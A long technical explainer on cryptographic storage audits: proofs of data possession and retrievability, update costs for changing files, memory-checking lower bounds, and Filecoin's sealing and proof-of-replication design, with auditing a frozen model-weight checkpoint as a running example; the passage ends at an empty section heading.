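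The answer is 40 bytes long at 80-bit security, twice the length of the secret-key version. A larger drawback is that tags take longer to make, since every block requires elliptic-curve operations instead of ordinary multiplication. *Lightweight Delegatable Proofs of Storage* describes a scheme that is as efficient as the secret-key ones and makes tags at least several hundred times faster than traditional publicly verifiable schemes. Not everyone can check its answers, but the owner can appoint an outside auditor and replace them at any time.

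*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) was the first paper to offer public verifiability, in a variant of S-PDP whose answers are slightly longer than a block. The proof wrongly assumed that two numbers would almost never share a factor. Ateniese and colleagues repaired the public version a few months later by limiting the size of the blocks.

A public checking key does not help if the prover holds the private key, because the prover can still make up a μ and sign a matching tag. A hash tree contains no secret, so nobody can fake an answer once the verifier has the right root. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) uses a hash tree for public auditing. A company that stores its own weights can use either a hash tree, which gives longer answers, or tags made by somebody else.

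### Measured speed

Ateniese and colleagues tested E-PDP, the weaker version, on a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV with 1 GB of memory and an 80 GB hard disk. They used 4 KB blocks and a 1,024-bit RSA modulus. The 2007 results are outdated, but the proportions are still instructive.

Checking every block of a 64 MB file took about 1.8 seconds. Sampling enough blocks to detect damage to 1% of them with 99% confidence took about 0.4 seconds. The full check took 1.0 second when the file was already in memory, so reading from disk accounted for the difference, and the server could compute proofs faster than the disk delivered data. In the sampled audit, reading from disk added only about 0.04 seconds, so arithmetic took most of the time.

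The 0.4 seconds may not apply to a large file on a hard disk, where the sampled blocks lie far apart. In a separate test on another disk, Ateniese and colleagues measured random reads at 463 KB per second. At that rate, reading 460 blocks of 4 KB would take about four seconds. Solid-state drives have since made scattered reads far faster.

Making the tags was the slowest step, at 162 KB per second. One such processor would need about 70 days to tag a one-terabyte checkpoint. The client has to do this only once and can divide the work among many processors. An earlier protocol that ran RSA over the entire file needed no block tags, but took more than 185 times as long as E-PDP to prove possession of a 768 KB file.

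### From possession to retrievability

Shacham and Waters argue that for most uses an audit should establish retrievability rather than possession. Possession allows for some missing blocks, and they doubt a user would be happy to lose a tenth of an accounting file.

An erasure code closes the gap, and their proof shows how in three steps:

1. A prover without the key cannot forge, so every answer that passes is the correct combination of blocks.
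2. If the prover passes often enough, the extractor can collect its answers and solve for a fraction ρ of the coded blocks.
3. The code rebuilds the file from any fraction ρ of its blocks.

Only the first step differs between the secret-key and public schemes. In the second step, "often enough" means a pass rate noticeably above ρ^l + 1/B, where l is the number of sampled blocks and B is the number of possible coefficients. The first term is the chance that the sample misses a loss too large for the code to repair, and the second is the error added by combining the blocks. With a code that doubles the file, 22 blocks and 22-bit coefficients bring the total below one in a million. The extractor works even on a prover that fails most audits, for instance because of a bad connection, whereas the scheme of Bowers and colleagues requires correct answers more than half the time.

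The same reasoning applies to any scheme that provably yields a fixed fraction of the blocks. Ateniese and colleagues had not shown in 2007 that their scheme does this. Shacham and Waters objected that the proof ruled out forged answers but did not show that anyone could extract the blocks from the answers. The 2011 version states a theorem that S-PDP guarantees possession, including that the blocks can be extracted, under the RSA and knowledge-of-exponent assumptions. Adding a code to E-PDP would be less convincing, because its audits show possession only of sums of blocks.

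Ateniese and colleagues also measured how much an error-correcting code reduces the attack's chance of success. The attack succeeds only if it destroys data and the audit misses it. They report that the code lowers this probability by eight orders of magnitude, from 10^-2 to 10^-10. Their example is a file of 128,000 blocks, with 12 check blocks for every 128, which adds 9.4% to the storage. The verifier samples 1,188 of the 140,000 coded blocks. If the server damages 1% of the blocks at random, the chance that some group loses 13 blocks and becomes unrecoverable is about two in a million, and the chance that the audit misses the damage is about six in a million. Multiplying the two gives a probability near 10^-11. They looked for the server's best strategy and found none that reached 10^-10.

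This result comes from a formula combined with simulated damage. The two ends of the range also describe different things, since 10^-2 corresponds to the chance that a 460-block audit misses the loss of 1% of a file. Without a code, deleting a single block destroys data, and a sample of 1,188 from 128,000 blocks would miss it 99% of the time. If every block matters, the code therefore helps more than the eight orders of magnitude suggest.

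As in the sentinel scheme, the server must not know which blocks are in the same group. Juels and Kaliski hide the groups by shuffling the whole file, but this makes the file slow to read in order. In a hard disk test by Ateniese and colleagues, shuffling cut sequential reading from 53,650 KB per second to 458. Reading speed did not change when they shuffled and encrypted only the check blocks and used a secret key to choose the members of each group. In their simulations, this method gave an attacker little advantage.

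Retrievability usually needs more server storage than possession because of the coding (Tan, Xie and Han, 2023). Possession may be enough if the owner has another copy to restore from, since the audit then only has to report the damage in time. Possession also suits large public collections, which the owner may want to leave unchanged.

### Tags after quantum computers

The RSA tags depend on the difficulty of factoring, and the BLS tags depend on the difficulty of discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. A prover with such a machine could derive the private key from the public one, delete the file, and answer every later challenge. Audits it passed before it had the machine would still count as evidence.

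The elliptic-curve version may become insecure sooner. At 128-bit security it needs curves of about 256 bits, a size that Valsorda believes is probably broken or badly weakened. The prudent assumption is that this includes the curves used for pairings until someone shows otherwise. The secret-key scheme of Shacham and Waters avoids both problems because it uses only symmetric cryptography and arithmetic modulo a prime.

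Some publicly verifiable schemes use lattices, grids of points in many dimensions on which some problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers. *Proofs of Retrievability with Public Verifiability from Lattices* (2025) describes a scheme whose security depends on two such problems, Ring-LWE and Ring-SIS, and is proved in the random oracle model. According to the paper, publicly verifiable schemes built from hash trees or general lattices already resist quantum attack but often perform worse than other existing constructions. The new scheme uses lattices with more algebraic structure, and in tests it performed comparably to some well-known schemes based on older assumptions. *Lightweight Proofs of Storage with Public Verifiability from Lattices* describes a related scheme that relies on Ring-SIS alone and aims to reduce the file owner's work.

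The owner of a frozen file can replace old tags with new ones by retrieving the file, checking all of it against a hash or the old tags, and tagging every block again. The owner has to do this before the old keys are broken, or else have an independent record, such as a hash noted when the file was frozen, to know that it is tagging the right data.

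## Files that change: update costs and a one-terabyte audit on Google Cloud

The schemes described so far assume that the owner prepares a file once and never changes it. Databases, shared drives and logs change every day, and in 2007 Juels and Kaliski named efficient updates as the main open problem for proofs of retrievability. Schemes for changing files appeared from 2009 onwards. In most of them, the file's owner both makes the edits and acts as the verifier.

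### Why edits and audits conflict

The redundancy that protects a file also means that a small edit changes much of the stored data. If a code doubles a file's size and can rebuild the file from any half of the coded blocks, then two files that differ in a single block must have coded versions that differ in more than half of their blocks. Otherwise, the coded versions would match on some half of the blocks, and a reader with only that half could not tell which file to rebuild. Changing one number in the one-terabyte checkpoint would therefore mean rewriting more than a terabyte of coded data.

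Coding the file in small groups limits how much each edit changes. With Juels and Kaliski's chunks of 223 data blocks and 32 check blocks, an edit changes one data block and its 32 check blocks. However, a prover that knows the groups can delete an entire group, and a small sample will almost certainly miss it. Cash, Küpçü and Wichs calculate in *Dynamic Proofs of Retrievability via Oblivious RAM* that plain grouping is safe only if the group and the sample both grow with the square root of the number of blocks in the file. For the checkpoint, that means about 15,600 blocks, or 64 MB, for each edit and each audit, ignoring constant factors.

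Shuffling the blocks of a frozen file into a secret order hides which ones belong to the same group, but the first edit reveals blocks from one group. The owner has to rewrite the data block and its 32 check blocks, and the prover sees which 33 positions change. The code can restore at most 32 missing blocks in a group, so the prover can destroy the edited data by deleting those 33. An audit of 460 random blocks would detect the deletion about once in 18,000 attempts.

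Edits also create a replay problem. After the owner replaces a block, the old block and its old tag still match, so a prover that never made the edit can return them and pass the check. Putting a version number in the tag helps only if the verifier knows the current version of every block, which for the checkpoint would require about a gigabyte of counters.

A Merkle tree solves this with one stored hash. To change block 3 of a four-block file, the verifier fetches the block and its path (h4 and h12) and checks them against the root it has stored. It then hashes the new block, combines the result with the same h4 and h12, and replaces the stored root with the new one. An old version of block 3 no longer produces the stored root. For the checkpoint, each edit involves 28 hashes.

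The verifier has to hold the newest root, which becomes difficult when several people edit the same file. A dishonest server can show one version to Alice and another to Bob, each with a consistent history. Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues note in *Iris* that SUNDR, an earlier file system, detects this only when the users communicate outside the system.

Even when the verifier has the right root, a random sample rarely includes the block that has just changed. A prover can store the new hashes, discard the new block, and pass nearly every audit of 460 random blocks. Cash and colleagues resolve this apparent conflict between efficient updates and efficient audits by making the audit more likely to check recently written data.

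### Skip lists, cached check blocks and hidden access patterns

In 2009, Erway, Küpçü, Papamanthou and Tamassia solved the replay problem for possession audits and dealt with insertions in *Dynamic Provable Data Possession*. In the scheme of Ateniese and colleagues, each tag depends on its block's position, so inserting a block at the start of a file would invalidate every tag after it. Erway and colleagues leave the position out of the tag and arrange the tags in an *authenticated skip list*. A skip list is an ordered chain with extra layers of links that jump over many items, so searching it is about as fast as searching a tree. Each node carries a hash, as in a Merkle tree, and a count of the blocks it leads to. The prover uses the counts to show that a tag belongs to, for example, the 5,000th block. An insertion changes the hashes and counts on only one path.

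For a 1 GB file, the dynamic scheme's reported proof size is 415 KB, with 30 milliseconds of extra computation. The static scheme's answers are far shorter, so the paths account for most of the proof. The dynamic scheme still has no erasure code, so it shows possession but not retrievability.

In 2012, Stefanov and colleagues added an error-correcting code in Iris, a file system for companies that keep their files in a public cloud. All traffic passes through a *portal*, a trusted computer on the company's premises. The portal raises a block's version counter at every write and includes the counter in the block's keyed hash. A Merkle tree protects the counters, and the portal keeps the root. One entry in the tree can cover a run of blocks with the same counter, so a file that users always write from beginning to end needs only one entry.

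The portal also keeps the check blocks in its own memory and copies them to the cloud only occasionally, for example once a week. The cloud provider sees which data blocks change but not which check blocks they affect. A secret key determines each data block's group and the check blocks it contributes to. The portal updates about 16 check blocks for each write.

For 1 TB of files, the check blocks take up 4 GB of the portal's memory, and an audit downloads about 18,800 blocks with their paths, or 94 MB. If a conjecture about random matrices is true, the download falls to 24 MB. The figure of 16 check blocks per write depends on the same conjecture. The audit needs far more than 460 blocks because the check blocks amount to only 0.4% of the data, so the code can repair only a very small loss. Even with these settings, there is a chance of up to 0.74% that the files are beyond repair after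 a passed audit. In the Iris paper's tests, the system handled up to 260 MB per second for 100 simultaneous users, limited by the network and hard drives.

In 2013, Cash and colleagues removed the need for a large local memory by using *oblivious RAM*, a technique that Goldreich and Ostrovsky had developed for running programs on untrusted memory. The owner keeps moving and re-encrypting the stored items, so the server can't tell which item the owner is accessing. Cash and colleagues split the file into small groups of blocks, encode each group, and put every coded block into this memory. The server can tell that an edit is happening but not which stored items form a group, so it can't target its deletions at a particular group.

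This arrangement also exposes a server that ignores the latest write. Every read passes through the area that holds recent writes, so the server can't tell whether the owner wants a recently written item or an old one. An audit of random blocks therefore also checks the newest data.

The usual definition of oblivious RAM is too weak for the proof because a server might manage to delete a whole group without knowing which group it was. Cash and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which this happens. They defined a stronger property, *next-read pattern hiding*, which requires that the server learn nothing from comparing several possible next reads that all start from the same state. They proved that one efficient existing design has this property after minor modifications.

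Hiding the accesses takes a lot of time and storage. Le, Huang and colleagues tested the scheme in 2023 on databases of 1 GB to 2 TB, in *Efficient Dynamic Proof of Retrievability for Cold Storage*. One update took between 0.5 and 42.6 seconds, and the server's storage was nearly seven times the size of the data.

### A coded log rebuilt in levels

Shi, Stefanov and Papamanthou avoided oblivious RAM in *Practical Dynamic Proofs of Retrievability* (2013). Their server keeps a current, uncoded copy of the data with a hash tree for ordinary reads. It also keeps a coded copy of the whole file as of the last full rebuild and a coded log of all writes since then.

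The log has levels that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 blocks and so on, doubling each time, and each level is either empty or full. The first write goes into the level for one block. That level is full when the second write arrives, so the server combines both blocks into the level for two and empties the smaller one. The third write goes into the smallest level. When the fourth arrives, the two smallest levels are full, so the server combines all four blocks into the level for four. A level of 1,024 blocks needs rebuilding at most once in 1,024 writes, so each level adds only a small amount of work per write on average. A file the size of the checkpoint needs about 28 levels.

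Each level is a single codeword, so a server gains no advantage from watching the edits. It has to lose a large share of a level to destroy any data there, and the audit samples every level separately. The newest writes are in the smallest levels, where the audit checks a large share of the blocks, so it quickly catches a server that skips those writes.

Etemad and Küpçü (2015), in *Generic Efficient Dynamic Proofs of Retrievability*, later showed how to build such schemes from a dynamic possession scheme, a static one and an erasure code. These parts all existed by 2009, so they argue that a solution was available four years before Cash and colleagues published theirs. They also describe speeding up updates by having the verifier store a little more, less than 3 MB for 10 GB of data.

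Le and colleagues built their scheme, *Porla*, on the coded log of Shi and colleagues and made the audits much shorter. In the older scheme, the server combines the sampled blocks into one, then sends the combined block and the tag of every sampled block. Porla's server sends a short commitment to the combined block and a proof that it knows the block's contents. For this proof, it treats the numbers in the block as the coefficients of a polynomial, which it evaluates at a point the verifier picks at random. The tags are additive, so one combined tag covers all the sampled blocks.

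| Scheme | Cost of one edit | Cost of one audit | Verifier's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erway and colleagues, 2009 (possession only) | New hashes on one path | 415 KB and 30 ms for 1 GB | One hash and the keys |
| Iris, 2012 | New hashes on one path, and about 16 check blocks in memory | 94 MB download for 1 TB | 4 GB for 1 TB |
| Cash and colleagues, 2013 | 0.5 to 42.6 seconds | 4.3 to 6.1 MB, 1.8 to 2.6 seconds | A short key and a little state |
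| Shi and colleagues, 2013 | 43 to 47 ms with 4 KB blocks | 56 to 328 KB | About 64 KB with 32 KB blocks |
| Porla, 2023 | 36 to 44 ms with 4 KB blocks | 0.31 KB | 32 bytes |

The figures in the last three rows come from tests by Le and colleagues. With larger blocks, Porla's edits take up to three times as long as those of Shi and colleagues. Both schemes need extra server storage about five times the size of the data. During an audit with 4 KB blocks, Porla's server read at most 13 MB from disk, even for a 2 TB database.

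Porla's commitments rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, which may no longer be secure. A server that could compute discrete logarithms on such a curve could replace each block with a single number and still produce valid proofs.

### An audit that leaves the file as it is

*Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (Anthoine, Dumas and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach, in which the server stores the ordinary file, without coding, and a small hash tree. The server reads the entire file at every audit rather than a sample, so each audit covers every block, including the most recent edits.

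The scheme treats the file as a square matrix M of numbers modulo a prime q. The verifier picks a secret row of random numbers, u, and computes v = uM in a single pass over the file. It keeps u and v. For an audit, it sends a random column of numbers, x, and the prover returns y = Mx. The verifier accepts if

u · y = v · x (mod q)

For an honest prover, both sides equal uMx. The verifier computes only two products, each of a short row and a short column, while the prover has to multiply the whole matrix.

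Take q = 101 and the four blocks from the earlier example, 12, 45, 8 and 30, arranged in two rows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of M | 12 | 45 |
| Row 2 of M | 8 | 30 |

Let the secret u be (3, 7). The verifier computes the first entry of v as 3 · 12 + 7 · 8 = 92, and the second as 3 · 45 + 7 · 30 = 345, which is 42 modulo 101. To audit, it sends x = (5, 9). The prover computes 12 · 5 + 45 · 9 = 465, or 61 modulo 101, and 8 · 5 + 30 · 9 = 310, or 7 modulo 101, and returns y = (61, 7). The verifier checks that 3 · 61 + 7 · 7 = 232 and 92 · 5 + 42 · 9 = 838 agree modulo 101. Both are 30, so the prover passes.

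Suppose the owner changes the last block from 30 to 31. The verifier uses a hash path to confirm that the old value was 30, then adds 7 · (31 − 30) to the second entry of v, making it 49, without reading the rest of the file. If the verifier repeats the challenge (5, 9), it expects 92 · 5 + 49 · 9 = 901, which is 93 modulo 101. A prover that ignored the edit would again return (61, 7), which gives 30, and fail. A prover with the new block returns (61, 16), and 3 · 61 + 7 · 16 = 295 is also 93 modulo 101.

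To pass with a wrong answer, the prover has to find an error whose product with u is zero. It never receives anything that depends on u, so it can only guess. In the example, a guess succeeds about once in a hundred attempts. Anthoine and colleagues use a 57-bit prime, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 10^17. Generating u from a single random number saves storage but raises the probability to at most about 1 in 380 billion for a 1 TB file. Both limits hold however much computing power the prover has, and only the hash tree depends on a cryptographic assumption.

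Unlike the key of a whole-file hash, the secret can be reused for any number of audits, because the random x changes each time and u stays hidden.

The answers also contain enough information to rebuild the file. If the verifier sends a second challenge, (2, 1), the prover returns (69, 46). The first row of the matrix must then satisfy 5a + 9b = 61 and 2a + b = 69 modulo 101, and the only solution is a = 12, b = 45. The second row follows in the same way. Rebuilding a matrix with n columns takes n linearly independent challenges. The extractor, which rebuilds the file from the answers, works if the prover answers at least half of its audits correctly, even if the prover chooses which audits to fail.

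### One terabyte on Google Cloud

Anthoine and colleagues tested files of up to 1 TB on Google's cloud service in 2021. They filled the files with random bytes and read them in pieces of seven bytes, so that each piece was smaller than the 57-bit prime and the processor could use ordinary machine arithmetic. A 1 TB file becomes a matrix with about 378,000 rows and as many columns. The server was in the central United States and the client was in western Europe. The client had a tenth of a processor core and 0.6 GB of memory.

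| Audit of 1 TB with the secret-key scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Data the server reads | The whole file |
| Server time, one core | 530 seconds |
| Server time, four cores | 278 seconds |
| Server time, sixteen cores | 251 seconds |
| Cost, four cores | 8 US cents |
| Data sent over the network | 5.9 MB |
| Network time | 1.8 seconds |
| Client's computing time | 0.01 seconds |

The client handled less than 6 MB in an audit of 1,000,000 MB. It can either store v, which takes about 3 MB, or encrypt v and leave it with the server. The second option reduces the client's storage to a key and a few short values but increases the data it downloads at each audit.

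Going from four cores to sixteen saved only 27 seconds and raised the cost to 17.5 cents, because the drives could not deliver more than about 4 GB per second. Auditing a 100 GB file that fitted into the larger machine's memory took under two seconds. On one core, the one-terabyte audit was about ten times faster than hashing the file with the standard Linux SHA-256 program, which took 90 minutes. The difference would be smaller on processors with special instructions for SHA-256.

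The price covers renting the server and its fast drives for the duration of one audit. Keeping the file on such drives all month costs extra, and auditing a file on slower storage would take longer. The cost grows in proportion to the file's size. At the same rate, auditing the 100-petabyte corpus once would cost about 8,000 dollars and take a single machine of this kind most of a year.

Whether reading the whole file is cheaper than a coded scheme depends on how often the audits run. Anthoine and colleagues estimate that the extra storage of other retrievability schemes would cost between 40 and 200 dollars a month for a 1 TB file. For 40 dollars a month, the owner could run 500 full audits, or about 16 a day. If a scheme's extra storage is five times the size of the data, the full read is cheaper up to about 80 audits a day. Le and colleagues found that Porla's audits of 2 TB were at least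 18,000 times faster, so a verifier who needs an answer within a second would have to pay for the storage.

A public version lets anyone run the audit. The owner publishes u and v as powers of a fixed element of an elliptic-curve group, which hides their values, and the auditor checks the equation in that form. Auditing 1 TB took 536 seconds on four cores and cost 15.5 cents, and the client's computing time rose from 0.01 to 17 seconds. Like Porla, this version relies on a 256-bit curve. A prover that could compute discrete logarithms on that curve could recover u and v, keep those few megabytes, and delete the file. The secret-key version doesn't have this weakness.

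### Extra storage against audit time

Anthoine and colleagues also proved that no proof of retrievability can avoid both extra storage and long audits. Let N be the number of bits in the file, s the extra bits the prover stores, c the bits the verifier stores, and t the number of bits an audit reads. Either the audit reads more than a quarter as many bits as the file contains, or

(s + c) · t / log₂ t ≥ N / 12

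The proof is an attack on any scheme that falls below this limit.

1. The prover flips about (N + s) / 4t randomly chosen bits of what it stores.
2. An audit reads only t bits, so it has at least a 75% chance of missing all the flipped ones.
3. The code has to undo the damage. With too little redundancy, there are more possible patterns of damage than the stored bits can distinguish, and for some files the original is almost certainly lost.

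The prover would then pass most audits without holding a recoverable file. No scheme can therefore combine, for example, extra storage proportional to √N with an audit that reads about log N bits.

The formula is a weak constraint in practice. For an audit that reads 460 blocks of the checkpoint, or about 15 million bits, it requires only about 130 KB of extra storage in total. No known retrievability scheme comes close to this limit. The formula does not apply to the matrix scheme, which reads everything, and the schemes with codes store far more than the minimum. Better schemes may exist between these two extremes.

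The proof uses only audits and the recovery of the file, so the limit applies to frozen files as well as changing ones.

### The cost of checking every read

A sampled audit that misses a bad block today can still find it next week, but a program that works directly on remote data needs to know at once whether each value it reads is current. A *memory checker* sits between the user and an untrusted memory, keeps a small trusted store, and returns either the correct latest value or an error for each read. Blum and colleagues introduced the idea in 1991, and their hash-tree solution takes about log n accesses per read or write in a memory of n items.

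Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved in 2024 that this is nearly the best possible. If the checker's own storage is p and it makes q accesses per operation, then

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

Unless the checker stores almost as much as the memory itself, q must be at least proportional to log n / log log n. For 2^28 items, this expression is about 6, compared with 28 hashes in a binary tree, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. Some schemes match the bound. The result covers checkers that pick their accesses at random or choose each one based on the last, and it holds under any cryptographic assumption. An earlier proof by Dwork and colleagues covered only checkers with a fixed pattern of accesses.

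The simplest case, a checker that makes one access per operation, shows roughly why. Suppose a memory contains only zeros, and the user stores a random string of bits in it by writing a one wherever the string has a one. Someone with the old all-zero memory and the checker's current private store can recover the whole string by checking every position. Positions that should still be zero pass the check, and positions that should now be one give an error or a one, because the checker never accepts a stale value. The private store must therefore be at least as long as the string. Boyle and colleagues needed a much more complicated version of this compression argument for the general case.

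Reads can still take few accesses if writes take many. Dwork and colleagues gave designs in which, for n items, a read takes about log_d n accesses and a write about d · log_d n, for any chosen d. With 2^28 items and d = 128, reads take about 4 accesses and writes about 512, ignoring constant factors. Boyle and colleagues proved that if reads take a constant number of accesses, the number of accesses per write must grow as some power of n.

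A frozen file is at one extreme of this trade-off because nobody writes to it, so it doesn't matter how much work a write takes. One tag per block, computed from the block and its position, is enough to check any read, because there is no older version the prover could substitute. The proof relies on writes that leave stale values behind, so it doesn't apply to a frozen file.

The bound applies to *online* checkers, which have to catch an error at the read where it occurs, so it also doesn't cover occasional audits of files that change. *Offline* checkers report whether something went wrong only after a batch of operations, and Boyle and colleagues note that some need only a constant number of extra accesses per operation on average. A weekly audit can tolerate that delay, and a sampled audit checks only some of the blocks.

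### Frozen weights, new versions and growing logs

A company with frozen weights gains nothing from the coded logs and hidden accesses, which multiply its storage to make edits efficient. The matrix audit is useful even without edits because it detects a single changed bit in the one-terabyte checkpoint almost every time, which checking a small sample almost never does. The company can use one secret for the life of the file and store the weights in whatever format its software needs.

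As with sentinels and tags, the outsider has to prepare the secrets, because anyone who knows u and v can pass without the file. In the example with u = (3, 7), the original v and the challenge (5, 9), the forged answer (10, 0) also gives 30. Preparation for 1 TB, including the hash tree, took 46 minutes on one core in the tests. If the company doesn't encrypt the weights first, each answer reveals about 1/378,000 of the information in the file.

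Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, usually changes nearly all the weights, so updating the old file in place would save nothing and would destroy the earlier version. Treating each fine-tuned model as a new frozen file with its own root or secret is simpler. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter, so the only extra work for the outsider is preparing and auditing the adapter.

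When a company keeps many frozen versions, the list of versions can be out of date even though the blocks in each version never change. Every listed file may be intact while the company's newest model is missing from the list. The outsider therefore needs a current, numbered list and needs to learn of each new version when the company makes it.

Logs grow at the end and don't change elsewhere, so most of a log can be audited like a frozen file. The owner can close a segment every day, encode it and have it audited, and the verifier can read the short open segment in full. The matrix audit also works with growing files, but the verifier has to see each new entry as it arrives. The entry counts as a change from zero, so the verifier multiplies it by the corresponding element of u and adds the result to one element of v.

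A prover can also cut off the end of a log, and the verifier can detect this only if it knows the log's current length or latest root.

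## Filecoin: proving that paid-for copies exist

Filecoin is a public market for file storage that opened in 2020. Protocol Labs' *Filecoin* (2017) describes the design. Anyone with spare disks can register as a storage provider, and clients pay providers to keep their files. No company runs the market. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records the deals, holds a deposit from each provider and checks the audits. Providers also earn *block rewards*, newly issued currency that the network pays out in proportion to the storage each one pledged.

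A provider therefore earns more by appearing to store more, and its clients are strangers who have no reason to trust it without an audit. A client may also pay three providers to store a copy each, so that one disk failure or bankruptcy does not destroy the file. The audit then has to establish how many copies exist, as well as whether the file survives.

### Three ways to pass an ordinary audit

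A spot check shows only that the prover could obtain the sampled blocks in time to answer. *Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) describes three attacks that exploit this.

In a *Sybil attack*, one operator registers under several names, promises a copy under each and stores the file once. Separate providers can collude to do the same. The blog Hacking Distributed (2018) describes three servers that share one copy and fetch from each other whatever an auditor asks for. Every block is genuine and every Merkle path is correct, but the client pays for three copies and could still lose the file to one disk failure.

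In an *outsourcing attack*, the provider stores none of the data and fetches the requested blocks from another provider after the challenge arrives. A challenge for 460 blocks of the one-terabyte checkpoint would require fetching only 1.9 MB.

In a *generation attack*, the provider chooses the file it claims to store. A short program can turn a 32-byte seed into a petabyte of random-looking data and recompute any block on request. The provider poses as a client, pays itself to store the output, and collects block rewards for a petabyte it doesn't have. Cloud companies rarely face this problem because nobody rewards them for storing data they generated themselves.

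A client can defeat the first two attacks by encrypting each copy under a different secret key, since a provider can't turn one encrypted copy into another without the keys. Benet and colleagues consider this too expensive. Encryption also fails when the client is secretly the provider and so knows the keys. Filecoin pays rewards to providers, so its proofs have to work even in that case.

### Sealing a copy

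Benet and colleagues' remedy is for the provider to convert each copy into a unique encoded version, called a *replica*, which the network then audits. The conversion, called *sealing*, must be slow enough that a provider that kept only the original file could not recreate the replica between the challenge and the deadline. They suggested making sealing take 10 to 100 times as long as answering a challenge honestly. They call the resulting proof a *proof of replication*.

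Protocol Labs' *Filecoin Proof of Useful Space* (2023) describes the version the network adopted. Providers store data in *sectors* of 32 or 64 GiB, and a 32 GiB sector holds about 1.07 billion 32-byte blocks. Sealing takes five steps.

1. The provider computes the Merkle root of the data. It hashes the root together with its own identity, the sector's number and a value from the current state of the blockchain, which gives the replica a unique identifier.
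2. It computes 11 layers of labels, with one 32-byte label per block in each layer. Each label is a SHA-256 hash of the identifier, the block's position and up to 14 other labels, six from the same layer and eight from the layer before.
3. It adds each label of the last layer to the matching block of data. The sums form the replica.
4. It posts a commitment to the replica and the labels on the blockchain, along with a deposit.
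5. It waits 75 minutes. A public random number then selects 176 positions, and the provider proves that it computed the labels at those positions correctly in every layer.

Suppose a block contains the number 12, and the labels at that position are 23 for one replica and 64 for another. Adding the labels gives 35 in the first replica and 76 in the second. A provider that stores only the first replica can't answer a challenge about the second without computing the label 64, which depends on a long chain of other labels. To read the file back, the provider must recompute the labels and subtract them, so sealed data is slow to retrieve unless the provider also keeps an unsealed copy.

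The links within a layer make the work slow. Protocol Labs chose them so that any 80% of a layer's labels contain a chain at least a fifth as long as the layer. Each label in the chain depends on the one before, so extra processors can't compute the chain faster. In Protocol Labs' example, a $10,000 machine labels 15 sectors in three hours. The one-terabyte checkpoint would fill 30 sectors, so sealing one copy would take about six hours on that machine, plus the time to produce the proofs.

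The evidence for 176 positions would take up too much space on the blockchain, so the provider compresses it into a *SNARK*, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly. A provider that falsified more than 3.9% of the labels in some layer would pass this check less than once in a thousand attempts.

### Grinding, and why the provider has to wait

A provider with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a challenge can still cheat if it can retry until it gets an easy one, which is called *grinding*. Suppose the network derived the challenge by hashing the provider's own commitment. A cheating provider could compute the challenge in private. If it couldn't pass, it could change one false label, redo a few dozen hashes and get a new commitment with a new challenge. After about a thousand attempts, it would probably find a challenge it could pass. Grinding would defeat an audit of 460 blocks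 even faster, because a prover that has lost 1% of a file passes about one audit in a hundred.

Filecoin prevents this by making the provider commit before the random number is published. The number comes from *drand*, a public service that a group of organisations runs jointly. According to Filecoin Onchain Cloud's *Proof of Data Possession (PDP)*, no single member controls the output and nobody can predict it. The provider can't influence the number, and it loses a deposit worth 20 days of the sector's expected block rewards if it doesn't follow its commitment with a valid proof. By Protocol Labs' formula, a deposit of about two days' rewards would be enough to make cheating unprofitable, even for a sector that lasts five years.

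The 75-minute wait guards against a provider that tries to rewrite the ledger after seeing the random number. The newest entries on a blockchain are not yet final, and a powerful participant can sometimes replace them. A provider could read the random number, build a faulty replica whose errors avoid the selected positions, and then try to replace the recent entries so that its commitment appears to come before the number. Protocol Labs found in simulations that after 75 minutes this has a negligible chance of success, as long as the attacker controls no more than a third of the network's storage power.

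### Proofs over time

A proof of replication shows that the provider created the replica, but the provider could delete it the next day. The 2017 design added a *proof of spacetime*, a chain of audits in which each proof determines the next challenge, so that a long chain would be evidence that time had passed. The network now audits every sector every day instead.

Filecoin's *Storage proving* describes a day divided into 48 windows of 30 minutes, with each group of sectors assigned to one window. The provider reads a random number ten minutes before a group's window opens and must post a proof before the window closes, so it has 40 minutes to answer. The number selects ten positions per sector, and one SNARK can cover 2,349 sectors, or about 81 TB.

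Because the check samples only ten positions, a provider that has kept no more than 80% of a replica may still pass up to 35% of the time, according to the security analysis. The rest of the time it has to recompute a chain of about 215 million labels, which takes little more than three minutes at the speed of Protocol Labs' example machine. The deadline therefore does not stop a provider that throws data away and recomputes it every day.

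Protocol Labs instead argues that storing the replica is cheaper, and puts the expected cost of recomputing it at 3.15 times the cost of storage. The prices in its own calculation give a ratio of only about 1.3. Disks at 18 dollars per terabyte over two years, with a quarter extra for redundancy, cost about 0.11 cents a day per sector, and the formula for recomputing gives about 0.14 cents. Honest storage is still cheaper, but a modest fall in the cost of hashing could reverse that.

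A separate audit relies on time instead of cost. When the network picks a provider to add the next block to the blockchain and collect the reward, the provider must answer for 66 positions in a randomly chosen one of its sectors within 30 seconds. Protocol Labs estimates that recomputing the replica's chain would take about 35 seconds even on a specialised chip. That margin is far smaller than the factor of 10 to 100 in the original proposal, but a provider that deletes a tenth of its replicas can still expect to lose about a tenth of its profit from block rewards.

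Providers also face financial penalties for failing the daily audit. Under the 2023 rules, a healthy sector that misses one proof loses its rewards until it recovers. If it stays faulty, the provider pays a fee of 3.51 days' rewards for each further day, and after 14 days the network ends the sector and charges up to 90 days' rewards. Protocol Labs calculated that a daily fee of about 2.1 days' rewards would be enough to make abandoning a sector unprofitable.

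The blockchain accepts most daily proofs without checking them. Anyone then has 15 hours to dispute a proof and can earn a reward for exposing a false one. The fee for a false proof is 5.51 days of the storage provider's rewards. By Protocol Labs' formula, this makes cheating unprofitable if people dispute a little over a third of false proofs in time.

Sealing shows that separate replicas take up separate space, but two of them can be on the same drive. A provider can also keep its replicas in somebody else's data centre, because 40 minutes is enough time to fetch ten blocks per sector. A client who wants protection from fire or bankruptcy needs other evidence of where the copies are and who controls them.

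### The lighter scheme of 2025

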